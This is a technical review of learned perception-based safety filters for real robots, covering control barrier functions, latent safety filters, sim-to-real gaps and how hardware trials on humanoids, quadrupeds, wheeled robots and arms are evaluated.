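# Learned Perception-Based Safety Filters on Real Robots: What Evidence Is Needed Beyond Simulation

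## What the filter does and what changes when it leaves the simulator

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches a robot's motors. The commands come from a nominal policy, which may be a hand-written controller, a trained neural network or a person using a joystick. The filter passes on commands that look safe and changes or replaces the rest. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) divides the filter into a monitor that assesses the command, a rule for intervening, and a fallback behaviour, such as braking, that is always available.

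Much of the appeal of a safety filter is that engineers can build the nominal policy for the task alone and reuse one filter across many policies. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They applied a single filter to a human operator's commands and then to two trained policies, one of which had learned from demonstrations that would normally end in a spill.

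Older filters take as input the exact positions and speeds of everything relevant. A learned perception-based filter has only camera images, depth measurements or lidar (laser range scans), which it turns into a safety judgement using neural networks. Researchers have tested most such filters mainly in simulation, with a few trials on hardware.

### One pass through the loop

Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, built a filter of this kind for the Unitree G1, a walking robot 1.32 m tall. A simple controller steers towards a target point by proposing a forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. An external computer receives this command along with 15 camera images and about 7 lidar scans a second. Its networks compress the sensor data, and another network scores the command. If the score is above a threshold, the command goes through unchanged; otherwise, a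 second policy, trained only to avoid obstacles, replaces it. The robot's own walking controller then turns the chosen speeds into joint movements, and the cycle repeats with new sensor data.

An override therefore changes what the sensors pick up next. A filtered robot ends up in places where the unfiltered robot never went, and a network trained only on unfiltered runs has no examples of them, a problem called closed-loop distribution shift. For this reason, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected half their simulated runs with a filter switched on when they trained a camera-only filter for a wheeled robot (*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*).

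### Failure and the point of no return

The failure set contains the states that count as harm, such as contact with a person or sweets on the table. The unsafe set contains those states and every state from which harm will follow whatever the robot does. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has hit nothing yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

Nakamura and colleagues show the difference in a simulated task where an arm pulls a green block out from between two red ones. The arm may touch and tilt the red blocks, but knocking one over is a failure. In one run the red blocks lay flat at step 28, and a network trained to recognise failures flagged only that image. The filter's estimate of the unsafe set already included step 14, when the blocks had begun to tip. By then no action can prevent the failure, so a filter has to reject the command that leads to that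 state.

### Two standard constructions

One construction computes a safety value function *V*. It starts from a margin *l(s)*, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For an obstacle, the distance to its surface will do. Write *f(s, a)* for the state that follows *s* when the robot takes action *a*. Then

V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }.

The maximum picks the best available action, and the minimum keeps the smaller of the current margin and the best margin achievable later. *V(s)* is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from *s* onwards. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. For a robot driving straight at a wall, the best action is full braking, so *V* is the distance to the wall minus the braking distance.

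The filter passes the nominal action if *V(f(s, a))* stays above a threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest value. The threshold is zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 on the real arm. They note that practitioners set it above zero to allow for delay and numerical error.

Computing *V* exactly means filling in a grid of states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables. Beyond that, engineers train a network to approximate *V*, but according to the review, filters built on these networks come with no guarantees.

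The other construction is the control barrier function, or CBF. It is a function *h(x)* that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary. One could demand that *h* never decrease, but then the robot could never move closer to anything, which, as Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, gets in the way of the task. The CBF condition is looser. It lets *h* fall, but ever more slowly as it nears zero:

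dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. For many robots the command *u* enters the equations of motion linearly, as dx/dt = f₀(x) + g(x)u, where f₀ describes the motion without any command. The condition then becomes ∇h(x)·(f₀(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)), a linear constraint on *u*. At each control step the filter solves a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖u − u_nominal‖² subject to the CBF condition and the motor limits.

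The filter leaves a command unchanged if it already meets the condition. Otherwise, it makes the smallest correction that meets the condition, if one exists. Each obstacle adds its own constraint, and with several obstacles these constraints can conflict.

Switching replaces the whole command, so the robot can jerk back and forth at the boundary if the nominal policy keeps steering it towards danger. The quadratic program gives smoother motion. The two constructions overlap, because a smooth enough value function is itself a valid CBF. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews a related family of filters, which instead check that a prepared fallback manoeuvre will still work after the nominal command.

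The smallest correction is not always the safest. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), minimal corrections could keep the payload near the edge of the danger zone. They left considerably more residual hazard than backing away did, without measurably increasing the number of completed tasks.

### What the networks learn

In a value-function filter, networks can replace the margin, the dynamics and *V*. The margin can be a classifier trained on labelled images, which is useful for spills because no simple formula describes them. The dynamics can be a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed description of the observations will change under an action. If *V* is defined on that compressed description, the filter is called a latent safety filter. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang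 and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the modular approach, in which one network first estimates interpretable quantities such as positions and a conventional filter then uses those estimates.

In a CBF filter, the learned part is usually *h*, which is trained on expert demonstrations or on states labelled safe and unsafe. Guerrier and colleagues attribute the interest in learning to the difficulty of designing a good *h* by hand, even with a model of the robot and its surroundings.

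Both constructions also take the true state as input, which isn't available on a real robot. Yoo and colleagues deal with this by training a student network to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a CBF program that runs in a photorealistic simulator with access to the exact position of every obstacle. The student receives only three camera frames, the robot's speed and the proposed command. The teacher may react only to people who appeared in those frames, because otherwise the student would have to learn responses to people missing from its input.

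Averaged over three simulated scenes and three nominal policies, 53.0% of runs were free of collisions without a filter, 91.5% with the teacher, and 86.1% with the student. The student keeps most of the benefit without access to the true state. However, the mathematical argument for safety no longer holds, because at run time a network only imitates the program that checks the constraint. Other researchers keep the program and tighten its constraint to cover measurement error.

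### A stopping distance, worked through

A robot that moves towards a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s² needs v²/2b = 0.25 m to stop. In a simulator with perfect range readings and instant response, a filter that brakes at 0.25 m always stops the robot just short of the wall.

Now suppose 0.2 s pass between the measurement and the start of braking. The robot covers another 0.2 m in that time, so it needs 0.45 m. If the range reading can also be 0.15 m too long, the robot needs 0.60 m.

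The filter tuned in the simulator still brakes at 0.25 m. With the delay alone, the robot is 0.05 m from the wall when the brakes engage, and it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s. With the range error as well, the true distance is 0.10 m when the measured distance is 0.25 m, so the robot hits the wall at full speed before braking begins. The rule was correct in the simulator, so the simulated results would not have revealed these failures.

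Adding the missing 0.35 m to the margin fixes this, and it restricts the robot less than it might seem, because most of the added distance shrinks as the robot slows. At a crawl, only the 0.15 m for range error remains. But the designer needs measurements from the robot to know that the delay is 0.2 s and not 0.4 s, and that the range error never exceeds 0.15 m, even in front of glass or in low sun.

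### Where the gap comes from

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and on the physical robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the difference between the simulated and real worlds from the difference in one policy's performance across them. People often confuse the two. A crude simulator can be good enough for a policy that tolerates its errors. This is only partly reassuring for a filter, because its average performance may be the same in simulation and on the robot while its performance in rare, dangerous cases differs.

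For a camera, the obvious source of mismatch between simulation and reality is appearance. Fast renderers leave out lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortion. Depth images and point clouds usually transfer better than colour images, according to the survey, though simulated depth cameras tend to omit the shadows and interference of real ones.

Many simulators model sensor noise as random errors of fixed size, whereas real errors depend on distance, lighting and surface, and they persist over time. Li's filter averages its features over the last ten frames. This removes independent errors well, but it doesn't remove an error that repeats in every frame, such as one caused by a glass door.

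A filter cannot react to obstacles outside its sensors' field of view. The lidar on Li's robot covers the full circle horizontally but only 7° above the horizontal, so at 1 m it misses a shelf edge or anything else more than about 12 cm above the sensor.

The 0.2 s delay in the stopping example is also plausible. At 7 scans a second, a lidar reading can be 0.14 s old before any computation starts. Transmission and motor lag add to the delay, but simulators commonly assume nearly perfect communication and instant motor response.

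Onboard computing also matters. The filter of Yoo and colleagues takes 9.2 ms per decision on the robot's own computer, which is negligible. Li ran the networks on an external machine because the onboard computer is small, which adds a connection that can lag or drop out. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that filters built on pre-trained vision networks are suitable for real-world deployment. They tested the filters in four simulated environments and recorded each filter's size and speed. Those two measurements help show whether a filter fits on a robot, but not whether it reads real images correctly.

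Contact and actuator dynamics change how the robot responds to a command. Simulators simplify friction and treat bodies as rigid, so a grasp that holds in simulation may slip on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues also note that the motors can deliver less torque as the battery's voltage drops, so the braking figure of 2 m/s² would become too high over the course of a day.

People are probably the hardest part. Simulated pedestrians mostly follow set patterns with a few basic reactions. Yoo and colleagues used simulated people to test how much a filter depends on its assumptions about human movement. When they removed the allowance for error in the person's estimated velocity, the share of runs that ended in a collision with the person rose from 10.8% to 15.3% for the student.

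### What to count

Five measures recur in the evidence.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Trials with at least one collision | All trials |
| Miss rate | Dangerous commands that the filter lets through or fails to correct in time | All dangerous commands |
| False intervention rate | Overrides of commands that were in fact safe | All safe commands |
| Intervention rate | Control steps at which the filter changes the command | All control steps |
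| Unfinished tasks | Trials with no collision that never reach the goal | All trials |

Even collision rates can seldom be compared directly across experiments, because the definition of a collision varies. In simulation, Li counts any contact force above 0.1 N as a collision, except at the ankles, so a light brush against a bin counts. In the block task, touching is allowed.

Making a filter stricter can also leave more tasks unfinished. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with an alternative that rejects any command above a set risk level. When they halved that level, blocks fell in 22% of runs instead of 28%, but unfinished tasks rose from 4% to 70%. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends tracking the intervention rate alongside the success rate. A low intervention rate by itself could mean that the nominal policy is safe or that the filter fails to detect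 hazards.

A filter's error rate can look very different depending on the denominator. On a simple simulated car for which the exact answer can be computed, Nakamura and colleagues' camera-based filter wrongly labelled 0.3% of all states safe, which is about 1.4% of the truly unsafe states. For a comparison filter with access to the true state, the figures are 1.1% and 5%. The two filters still have almost identical overall accuracy scores, because the camera-based one more often labels safe states unsafe.

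A filter can also be too cautious. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) discusses an earlier laboratory test with one participant in which a stopping rule missed nothing but gave false alarms on 65% of frames. The paper calls for reporting miss and false-alarm rates with their denominators, plus the number of whole dangerous events missed. *RESCUE* (2026) also considers the effects of acting on an alarm. Across 1,562 robot episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations of them, it found that monitors with good standard detection scores could still do more harm than good once false alarms, timing and the drawbacks of intervening were counted.

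Misses and false interventions are also hard to measure on hardware, because both depend on what would have happened if the filter had acted differently. *WAtcher* (2026) uses replay, counting a missed detection only if, from the same saved state, the accepted actions lead to the hazard again and holding still does not. This requires restoring the state exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real person walking past. *LabGuard* (2026), on rule-based guards for laboratory robots, reports false interventions only where it has labels for safe behaviour. Li's hardware trials report collisions, successes, speed, clearance and interventions, but not misses or false interventions.

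People who build and assess these filters disagree about which evidence should matter most, and many combine several views. Some think that extensive testing in a varied simulator, followed by a check on hardware, can show that a filter works. Others think the filter must learn from data recorded on the real robot, because no simulator reproduces its sensors and surroundings closely enough. Others take a more mathematical view and require a bound on the perception error and a proof that the robot stays safe for every error within it. The view closest to machinery standards is that an independent safety function should protect people, with the learned filter as an addition. Still others think that only a record of supervised operation, built up as the robot is given more freedom, can justify relying on the filter.

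## The case for simulation followed by a hardware check

Testing whether a filter stops a robot from hitting people requires sending the robot towards people many times, including with commands that would cause a collision. In a simulator, these trials cost little and injure no one. In simulated tests by Yoo and colleagues, the unfiltered robot hit the simulated person in 21.6% of runs. They ran 4,800 simulated episodes per site just to train their camera-only filter, more than any laboratory could run with real pedestrians.

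A simulator also stores the exact position and speed of everything in the scene, so it can label every moment correctly, including the right correction for a command the robot never executed. It can repeat a situation exactly. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, each trial used the same start, goal and pedestrian path for every filter and every nominal policy, so the pedestrian's behaviour can't explain why the robot collided under one filter but not another.

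On this view, hardware trials only need to show that the simulated behaviour carries over, not establish the failure rate from scratch, and a gross mismatch should appear quickly. The 0.2 s delay in the stopping example would send the robot into the wall on the first run, because it affects every approach. Yoo and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion from their hardware trials, stating that a filter distilled entirely in simulation transfers to the real world.

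The argument is weaker for mismatches that affect only a few runs, such as a glass door in one corridor, because a short hardware check can easily miss them. Researchers usually respond by making the simulator closer to the real site or more varied.

### A copy of each site

Yoo and colleagues took the first route. They used Gaussian splatting, which fits a great many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs to photographs of a place until the rendered blobs reproduce the photographs. A computer can then render the place from viewpoints that were never photographed. The team made virtual copies of an outdoor area, a lobby and a library, and added moving human figures. The training images therefore look much like what the robot's camera will record there.

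The teacher filter runs inside this copy but may react only to what the student's three camera frames show. If it used more information, it would give different corrections for near-identical images, and a network trained to minimise squared error would learn their average. For example, if the teacher braked in one case and carried on in the other, the student would brake only partially in both.

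The teacher's calculation includes fixed obstacles only as the nearest surface in each direction within the camera's field of view. If a person was visible in one of the three frames but has since walked out of view, the calculation treats them as still moving at the velocity from the last sighting.

That assumption is often wrong, so the barrier needs a margin for it. The barrier for a moving person is

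h = v_x + λ·v_y² + μ,

where v_x is the relative velocity along the line between robot and person (negative when they are closing), v_y is the sideways relative velocity, and λ and μ are positive quantities that depend on the clearance. The robot may close in faster if it is passing to one side than if it is heading straight for the person. The teacher then replaces *h* with

h − β·σ_h,

where σ_h is the uncertainty in *h* caused by the uncertainty in the person's velocity, and β sets the degree of caution. Suppose a person walks straight at the robot, with a speed uncertain by 0.3 m/s, and β is 1. The permitted closing speed then drops by 0.3 m/s. The team assumed that pedestrians change speed more readily than direction, so the uncertainty is larger along the walking path than across it. This makes the filter more inclined to give way to someone crossing in front of the robot.

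They describe the margin as a precaution, not a probabilistic guarantee. Without it, the teacher's collisions with people rose from 7.3% to 12.1% of runs, while collisions with fixed obstacles and timeouts fell slightly.

Most commands are safe, and the teacher doesn't change those, so a student can score well by copying its input and ignoring the images. To prevent this, the team also trained the student to tell from the images alone whether a person was in view.

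Action augmentation is meant to teach the student where the boundary between safe and unsafe commands lies. For each recorded moment, the team generated extra commands close to the real one, across the robot's full range, and where the safety constraint cuts through that range. The teacher then computed its correction for each. The images stay the same, so this needed no further simulation, and it increased the number of samples per site from about 1.5 million to 12 million.

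Augmentation alone lowered the share of collision-free runs from 83.6% to 81.6% for students trained on data from a single nominal policy. Augmentation combined with data from all three nominal policies gave the best result, 86.1%. Ten real trials are too few to detect differences of a few percentage points, so comparisons like these practically require a simulator.

### The same filter on the robot

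Yoo and colleagues tested three nominal policies at each of the three sites. One had learned by imitation and one by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The third was ViNT, a public navigation network trained on data from many different robots. They ran 100 simulated trials for each combination of policy, site and filter. On the real robot, they ran 10 trials with the filter on and 10 with it off for each policy at each site, for 180 episodes in total. Five people who did not appear in the training data served as moving obstacles.

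Pooling the real trials across policies and sites gives 90 episodes with the filter and 90 without:

| Outcome | Simulation, no filter | Simulation, with filter | Robot, no filter | Robot, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 53.0% | 86.1% | 39 of 90 (43%) | 71 of 90 (79%) |
| Collision with a person | 21.6% | 10.8% | 29 of 90 (32%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| Collision with a fixed obstacle | 25.4% | 3.1% | 22 of 90 (24%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
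| Timeout | 4.1% | 12.1% | 2 of 90 (2%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| Goal reached without collision | 48.9% | 74.0% | 37 of 90 (41%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |

Simulation predicted the filter's benefit more accurately than the collision rate. The filter raised the share of collision-free runs by 33 percentage points in simulation and 36 on the robot, and it helped in all nine combinations of policy and site. However, 21% of filtered runs on the robot ended in a collision, compared with 14% in simulation.

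The extra collisions were with fixed obstacles, which the filtered robot hit about three times as often as the simulation predicted. It hit people about as often as predicted. This is surprising, because walls are much easier to simulate than pedestrians. Nine collisions are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the experiment doesn't isolate a cause. Furniture that had moved since the camera capture could explain the difference, as could the way the real robot brakes or turns.

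The averages also hide a case in which the robot passed closer to obstacles with the filter than without it. With the imitation policy outdoors, the filter raised the number of collision-free runs from four to eight out of ten, but three of those eight ran out of time. Mean clearance fell from 0.13 m to 0.07 m, even though failed runs count as zero and there were fewer of them with the filter. The five successful filtered runs therefore came within about 0.14 m of an obstacle on average, compared with about 0.43 m for the three successful unfiltered runs.

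This is good evidence that the filter makes these robots safer, but it doesn't justify relying on the filter around people. The robot still ran into someone in 10 of 90 episodes, close to the 10.8% rate predicted in simulation. A hardware check that confirms the simulation also confirms the simulated failure rate, which here is far too high for a filter working alone.

The other major limit is that the team trained a separate filter for each site and tested it at that same site. The 180 episodes therefore provide very little evidence of how a filter would perform in a fourth building, or in the library after someone rearranges the shelves. Yoo and colleagues leave the development of a single filter that works in unfamiliar places to future work.

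Building a new copy for each site may not be much work, though. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) needed 100 photographs and about 20 minutes, including reconstruction, to make a splat copy of a robot arm's workspace. Their filter monitors policies learned from demonstrations. To find where a policy fails, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, rotated them by up to 30° and disturbed the robot's commands in simulation. About 40% of the roughly 500 simulated runs per task failed, so collecting the same data on a real arm would have meant supervising about 200 failed grasps per task.

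They tested the filter on two real tasks and limit their assurance to the same 5 cm and 30°, with enough light to keep the object visible. The simulated copy combines rendered images with a model of how the arm moves, and they leave contact and friction to tests on the real robot. It would be hard to learn from such a copy about a grasp that looks right and then slips.

### Allowing for errors in the simulator

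The alternative to an accurate simulated copy is domain randomization, which trains the robot across many simulated settings of friction, mass and other properties in the hope that reality resembles one of them. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) showed why this may not be enough for safety. Its experiments trained whole control policies under a safety limit, without a separate filter, but the results bear directly on whether passing in simulation means passing on the robot.

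Let C be the expected total cost of unsafe behaviour, with later costs discounted by a factor γ per step. As and colleagues proved that

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ))·D,

where C_sim is the average cost across the randomized simulators. *D* is the average distance between the simulators' predictions of the next state and what would really happen, and *L* measures how sharply future cost changes with the state. If γ is 0.99, the fraction equals 99 times *L*, so a small error at each step can add up to a large one. A policy that only just meets the limit in simulation can break it on the robot.

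Computing *D* requires data from the real robot, so SPiDR instead uses a quantity computed in simulation. It applies the same action in several differently configured simulators and measures the variance *v* of the predicted next states. The training cost is c + λv, where *c* is the ordinary safety cost and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy learns to avoid situations in which the simulators' predictions differ widely, such as when a four-legged robot is about to stumble. Eight simulators were enough in the team's tests.

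A theorem also guarantees that a policy trained this way meets the limit in reality, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch. That condition can fail if every simulator leaves out the same effect, because their predictions will agree and the penalty will be close to zero. Randomizing friction, for example, doesn't correct an error in how all the simulators model contact.

The hardware trials used a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot (ten per policy). Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization met the safety limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both robots, while those trained with SPiDR stayed within it on both. A different learning algorithm produced the same pattern on the Go1. The extra caution did little harm to task performance, and on the car it improved the task score because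 the ordinary policy tended to overshoot its target.

Ordinary randomization is the standard remedy for the sim-to-real gap, but passing in simulation with it did not predict safety on these two robots. Five or ten real trials were enough to expose the problem, as a hardware check is meant to do. However, As and colleagues tested the method with image inputs only in simulation, on a pole swing-up and balancing task, so the hardware trials don't show whether it works with a real camera.

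### Barriers trained on synthetic maps

Giving the network a simpler input than an image can also shrink the gap. *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) used a map of the 6 m by 6 m area around the robot, with each cell marked as free or occupied. Such a map contains no colour or texture, so errors in rendering them don't matter.

The training data consisted of 20,000 maps, made by flipping and rotating 2,500 maps from a simulated warehouse. For each map, a numerical solver computed the safety value function on a grid, and the network learned to reproduce it. The robot drives at a constant 1 m/s and cannot brake, only steer, with a turning radius of at least 2 m. Whenever a new map arrives, a large network produces the settings for a small one, which the filter can evaluate 200 times a second. The barrier is therefore "observation-conditioned", meaning that each new observation produces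 a new barrier.

The network doesn't learn the whole barrier. It learns a correction *r* to the distance *d* from the nearest mapped obstacle:

h = d − r, with r ≥ 0.

The form of the network's output makes a negative *r* impossible, so *h* can never exceed *d*. The filter therefore cannot treat a spot inside a mapped obstacle as safe, however badly the network has learned. The filter can still underestimate how much room the robot needs to turn away, and it does not protect against obstacles missing from the map.

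With no further training, the filter completed all ten runs on the real robot among randomly placed static obstacles. A simpler version without the correction structure also completed all ten. Three planners without a filter completed seven, four and two runs out of ten.

In a recording from one of these layouts, the barrier value dipped slightly below zero several times, which the perfect score does not show. Derajić (2026) explains more fully in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that while the value is negative, the robot is outside the set where the theoretical safety guarantee holds. The robot hit nothing because the designers had enlarged the obstacles on the map by a safety margin, which prevented a collision while the filter steered the robot back to a positive value. The original paper attributed the dips to model mismatch and measurement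 noise, whereas Derajić says only that these may be the cause.

A collision count would treat such a run as a success. Recording the lowest barrier value in every run would make the same ten trials much more informative, because it would show how often the robot depended on the buffer.

The simulated drone experiments show the benefit of a larger number of runs. The filter succeeded in 91.5% of 200 runs in the kind of forest used for training, and in 90.5% when the obstacles had unfamiliar sizes. The team also flew a small real drone with the same network, but Derajić calls this a demonstration and not a statistical comparison.

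### How much hardware evidence papers offer

Yoo and colleagues report the same measures for the same conditions in simulation and on the robot, as Li does for the humanoid. But papers usually report much less about their hardware tests than about their simulations.

*Sim2CBF* (Knoedler, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs the simulator inside the filter. To judge a command, the filter simulates what would happen if the robot executed it and then switched to a backup behaviour, such as pulling the arm back. The hardware version compares nine candidate commands. It simulates 50 variations for each, plus 50 for the current state, and these 500 simulated futures per decision take 45 ms on average.

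The approach has an advantage when conditions change. In a simulated driving task, the team replaced two obstacles with one and updated the predictive model. The filter remained safe in 94% of runs, compared with 95% before, while the safety rate of a trained barrier fell from 100% to 11% without retraining. But any error in the simulator feeds into every decision the robot makes.

A simulated arm using the filter avoided toppling a box in 92% of 50 trials. The real arm was a different model, and Knoedler and colleagues present two representative trials on it but no success rate. These hardware trials show that the method can run on a physical robot, but they hardly test perception, because the arm located the box using printed markers and the team supplied the box's size and weight.

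Comparisons can also be uneven, with one method shown on hardware and the others in simulation. *Winning a Won Game*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), opens with a four-legged robot that has to jump a 25 cm gap. The robot makes the jump on hardware with the team's own filter, while the two alternative filters fail in simulation. The team's filter doesn't use learned perception, but this kind of uneven comparison is familiar.

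| Work | Simulated trials | Real trials |
|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 100 per policy, site and filter | 10 per policy, site and filter setting; 90 with the filter |
| As and colleagues | Several benchmarks, five training runs each | 5 per policy on the car, 10 per policy on the Go1 |
| Derajić and colleagues | 100 per setting for the ground robot, 200 for the drone | 10 per method for the ground robot |
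| Knoedler and colleagues | 50 for the box task | Two representative trials, no success rate |
| Lin and colleagues | 100 per controller and filter | 10 per controller, filter and floor; 100 with the filter |

Ten trials per condition is close to a convention, but a filter that succeeds in all ten could still have a substantial failure rate. The choice of conditions can matter as much as the number of trials, as the last row of the table best illustrates.

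In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) built a lidar filter for the Go1 and trained it on 1,000 random layouts of circular obstacles. They modelled the robot as a simple car that an opponent can push off course, rather than trying to simulate its legs accurately. While the robot is running, the filter estimates how strong the pushes are by comparing where the model predicted the robot would go over the previous two seconds with where it went. On a slippery floor the difference grows, and the filter intervenes earlier.

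They then tested five nominal controllers on a normal floor and on one with an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Pooled over the five controllers, the results were:

| Floor | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Slippery | 48 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

If Lin and colleagues had tested only on the normal floor, their filter would have looked nearly perfect. They also compared it with a rival filter, using one of the controllers. In ten trials on the normal floor, the rival had one collision and theirs had none, which is no real difference. On the slippery floor, an oiled tarpaulin, the rival had eight collisions and theirs had one. They would probably have learned much less from ten more trials on the normal floor.

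Lin and colleagues also calibrated the network by making the filter intervene earlier, at a predicted safety value of 0.49 m instead of zero. With this margin, the network overestimated safety in at most 1% of cases in a simulated validation set. They warn that this guarantee doesn't extend directly to the real world, where conditions may differ.

Their demonstrations in narrow corridors support this. They had to discard all lidar readings outside a 90° cone in front of the robot to get it through, which they attributed to the training layouts having few obstacles and no walls. They also switched off the calibration because the filter was too cautious in tight spaces. The corridor demonstrations therefore used a different filter from the one that had one collision in 50 trials.

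## The case for training on data from the real robot

A set of photographs and a model of how a robot drives can produce a useful simulation of a lobby, but an open bag of sweets is much harder to simulate. Whether the sweets spill when the robot lifts the bag depends on how stiff the bag is, how the sweets slide over each other and where the gripper pinches the plastic. Nakamura and colleagues argue that neither hand-written equations nor current high-fidelity simulators are good enough for such hazards. But a person can easily recognise a spill in an image, and a robot can record what led up to it. On this view, the filter should learn from the robot's own recordings, which contain the real physics and the real camera's flaws.

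The argument doesn't apply to every hazard beyond collisions, because increasingly capable simulators can supply the predictive model for failures such as a toppling cereal box, as Knoedler and colleagues point out. The case for recordings is strongest for tasks involving liquids, soft objects and loose contents. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* describes latent filters as practical safeguards for such tasks, though without strict guarantees.

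### From recordings to a filter

The latent safety filter of Nakamura and colleagues starts with an encoder, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers called the latent state, *z*. On the real arm, they used DINOv2, a vision network already trained on a large image collection, and did not train it further. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers.

A transition model then predicts the next latent state from the last three latent states and the arm's position readings and commands. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the encoding of the next camera image. This requires no labels, so even random arm movements are useful training data.

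The failure classifier gives each latent state a score *ℓ(z)*, which serves as the margin. Its training loss for one labelled image is

max(0, δ − ℓ(z)) if the image is safe, and max(0, δ + ℓ(z)) if it shows a failure,

where δ is a small positive number. The loss reaches zero only when safe images score at least δ and failures score at most −δ. If δ were zero, the network could score every image zero and incur no loss.

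The safety value function *V* follows the same logic as before, with *z* in place of the true state and the transition model in place of the true dynamics. The latent state has far too many dimensions for a grid, so a reinforcement-learning algorithm approximates *V* by trying out actions inside the transition model. Researchers call these predicted sequences the model's imagination. The algorithm solves

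V(z) = (1 − γ)·ℓ(z) + γ·min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) },

where *z′* is the predicted next latent state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes the repeated updates settle on a single answer. The arm spills nothing during this stage, because all the trial and error happens in the model. However, prediction errors build up over time. In a simulated car experiment, the team therefore started each imagined sequence from a recorded image and stopped it after 25 steps.

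At run time, the transition model predicts the latent state that the proposed command would lead to, and the arm's filter compares that state's value with its threshold. The filter repeats this check 15 times a second.

Errors in the encoder, transition model or classifier carry over into *V*. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurance because of such errors. Even a perfect solution would protect only against failures that the world model can predict.

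### The candy-bag experiment

The team recorded 1,300 trajectories on the real arm with two cameras. In 1,000 of them, the arm moved at random. In another 150, an operator lifted the bag without spilling anything, and in the last 150, the operator spilled sweets on the table while lifting it. The team labelled the visible failures by hand.

They then tested the filter with two policies trained by imitation. The weak policy learned from 100 demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end. The team had sealed the opening from the inside so nothing fell out, but the same movement usually empties an open bag. The strong policy learned from 100 demonstrations of a safe grasp around the middle. They ran each combination 15 times, excluding attempts in which the arm missed the bag, and counted even one Skittle on the table as a spill.

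| Policy | Spills without the filter | Spills with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11 of 15 runs (73%) | 4 of 15 runs (27%) |
| Strong | 1 of 15 runs | 1 of 15 runs |

The spills also became much smaller. The weak policy alone often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, three of the four spills were a single Skittle each, and the fourth was 24% of the bag.

For the weak policy, the team reported spills but not completed lifts, so a filter that never let the arm lift the bag would have scored perfectly. The strong policy kept lifting the bag successfully with the filter on, which is evidence that the filter doesn't simply prevent lifting. When a person controlled the arm, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed a side-to-side movement, but it didn't intervene when the person held the bag by its open end.

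This is impressive given that nobody had to describe the hazard in equations. But spills still occurred in roughly a quarter of runs, which is acceptable only because the contents were sweets.

### A bag that looks similar but moves differently

The training data contained only red Skittles bags on a wooden table. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a recorded unsafe lift with the bag in the same starting position each time, and the filter still prevented spills with green and purple Skittles bags and with a red bag on a black cloth.

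The filter failed to prevent spills from either the Classic or the Peanut M&M bags. With the Classic bag, it began to override the lift before anything fell out, but sweets still spilled. M&M bags are stiffer and more papery than Skittles bags, and their contents have different weights.

The team's explanation is that the encoder generalised but the transition model did not. DINOv2 produces similar features for bags that look alike, which is enough when the bags also move alike. The transition model had learned from a small dataset how one kind of bag moves, so it had no basis for predicting how a stiffer one would respond. The Classic bag fits this account, because the filter detected danger but its learned correction didn't work. This is still a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by comparing predicted and recorded latent states during the M&M lifts.

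If the explanation is right, passing a test with ten new bag colours is no evidence that the filter can handle a new material. Tests need to vary stiffness, weight and friction as well as appearance.

Tabbara and colleagues found a similar split between recognising hazards and predicting movement when they compared pre-trained encoders in simulation. In one task, a humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. They measured the average number of time steps per run in which the hand touched it, which was 4.98 without a filter. The encoders in this comparison were frozen, meaning that their weights stayed fixed:

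| Encoder | Filter judges the command directly | Filter first predicts the next latent state |
|---|---|---|
| R3M, trained on first-person video | 1.88 | 8.14 |
| DINOv2, using all image patches | 3.52 | 1.86 |

R3M was therefore good at representing what matters for safety but poor at supporting predictions. With the prediction step, a filter built on it was worse than no filter.

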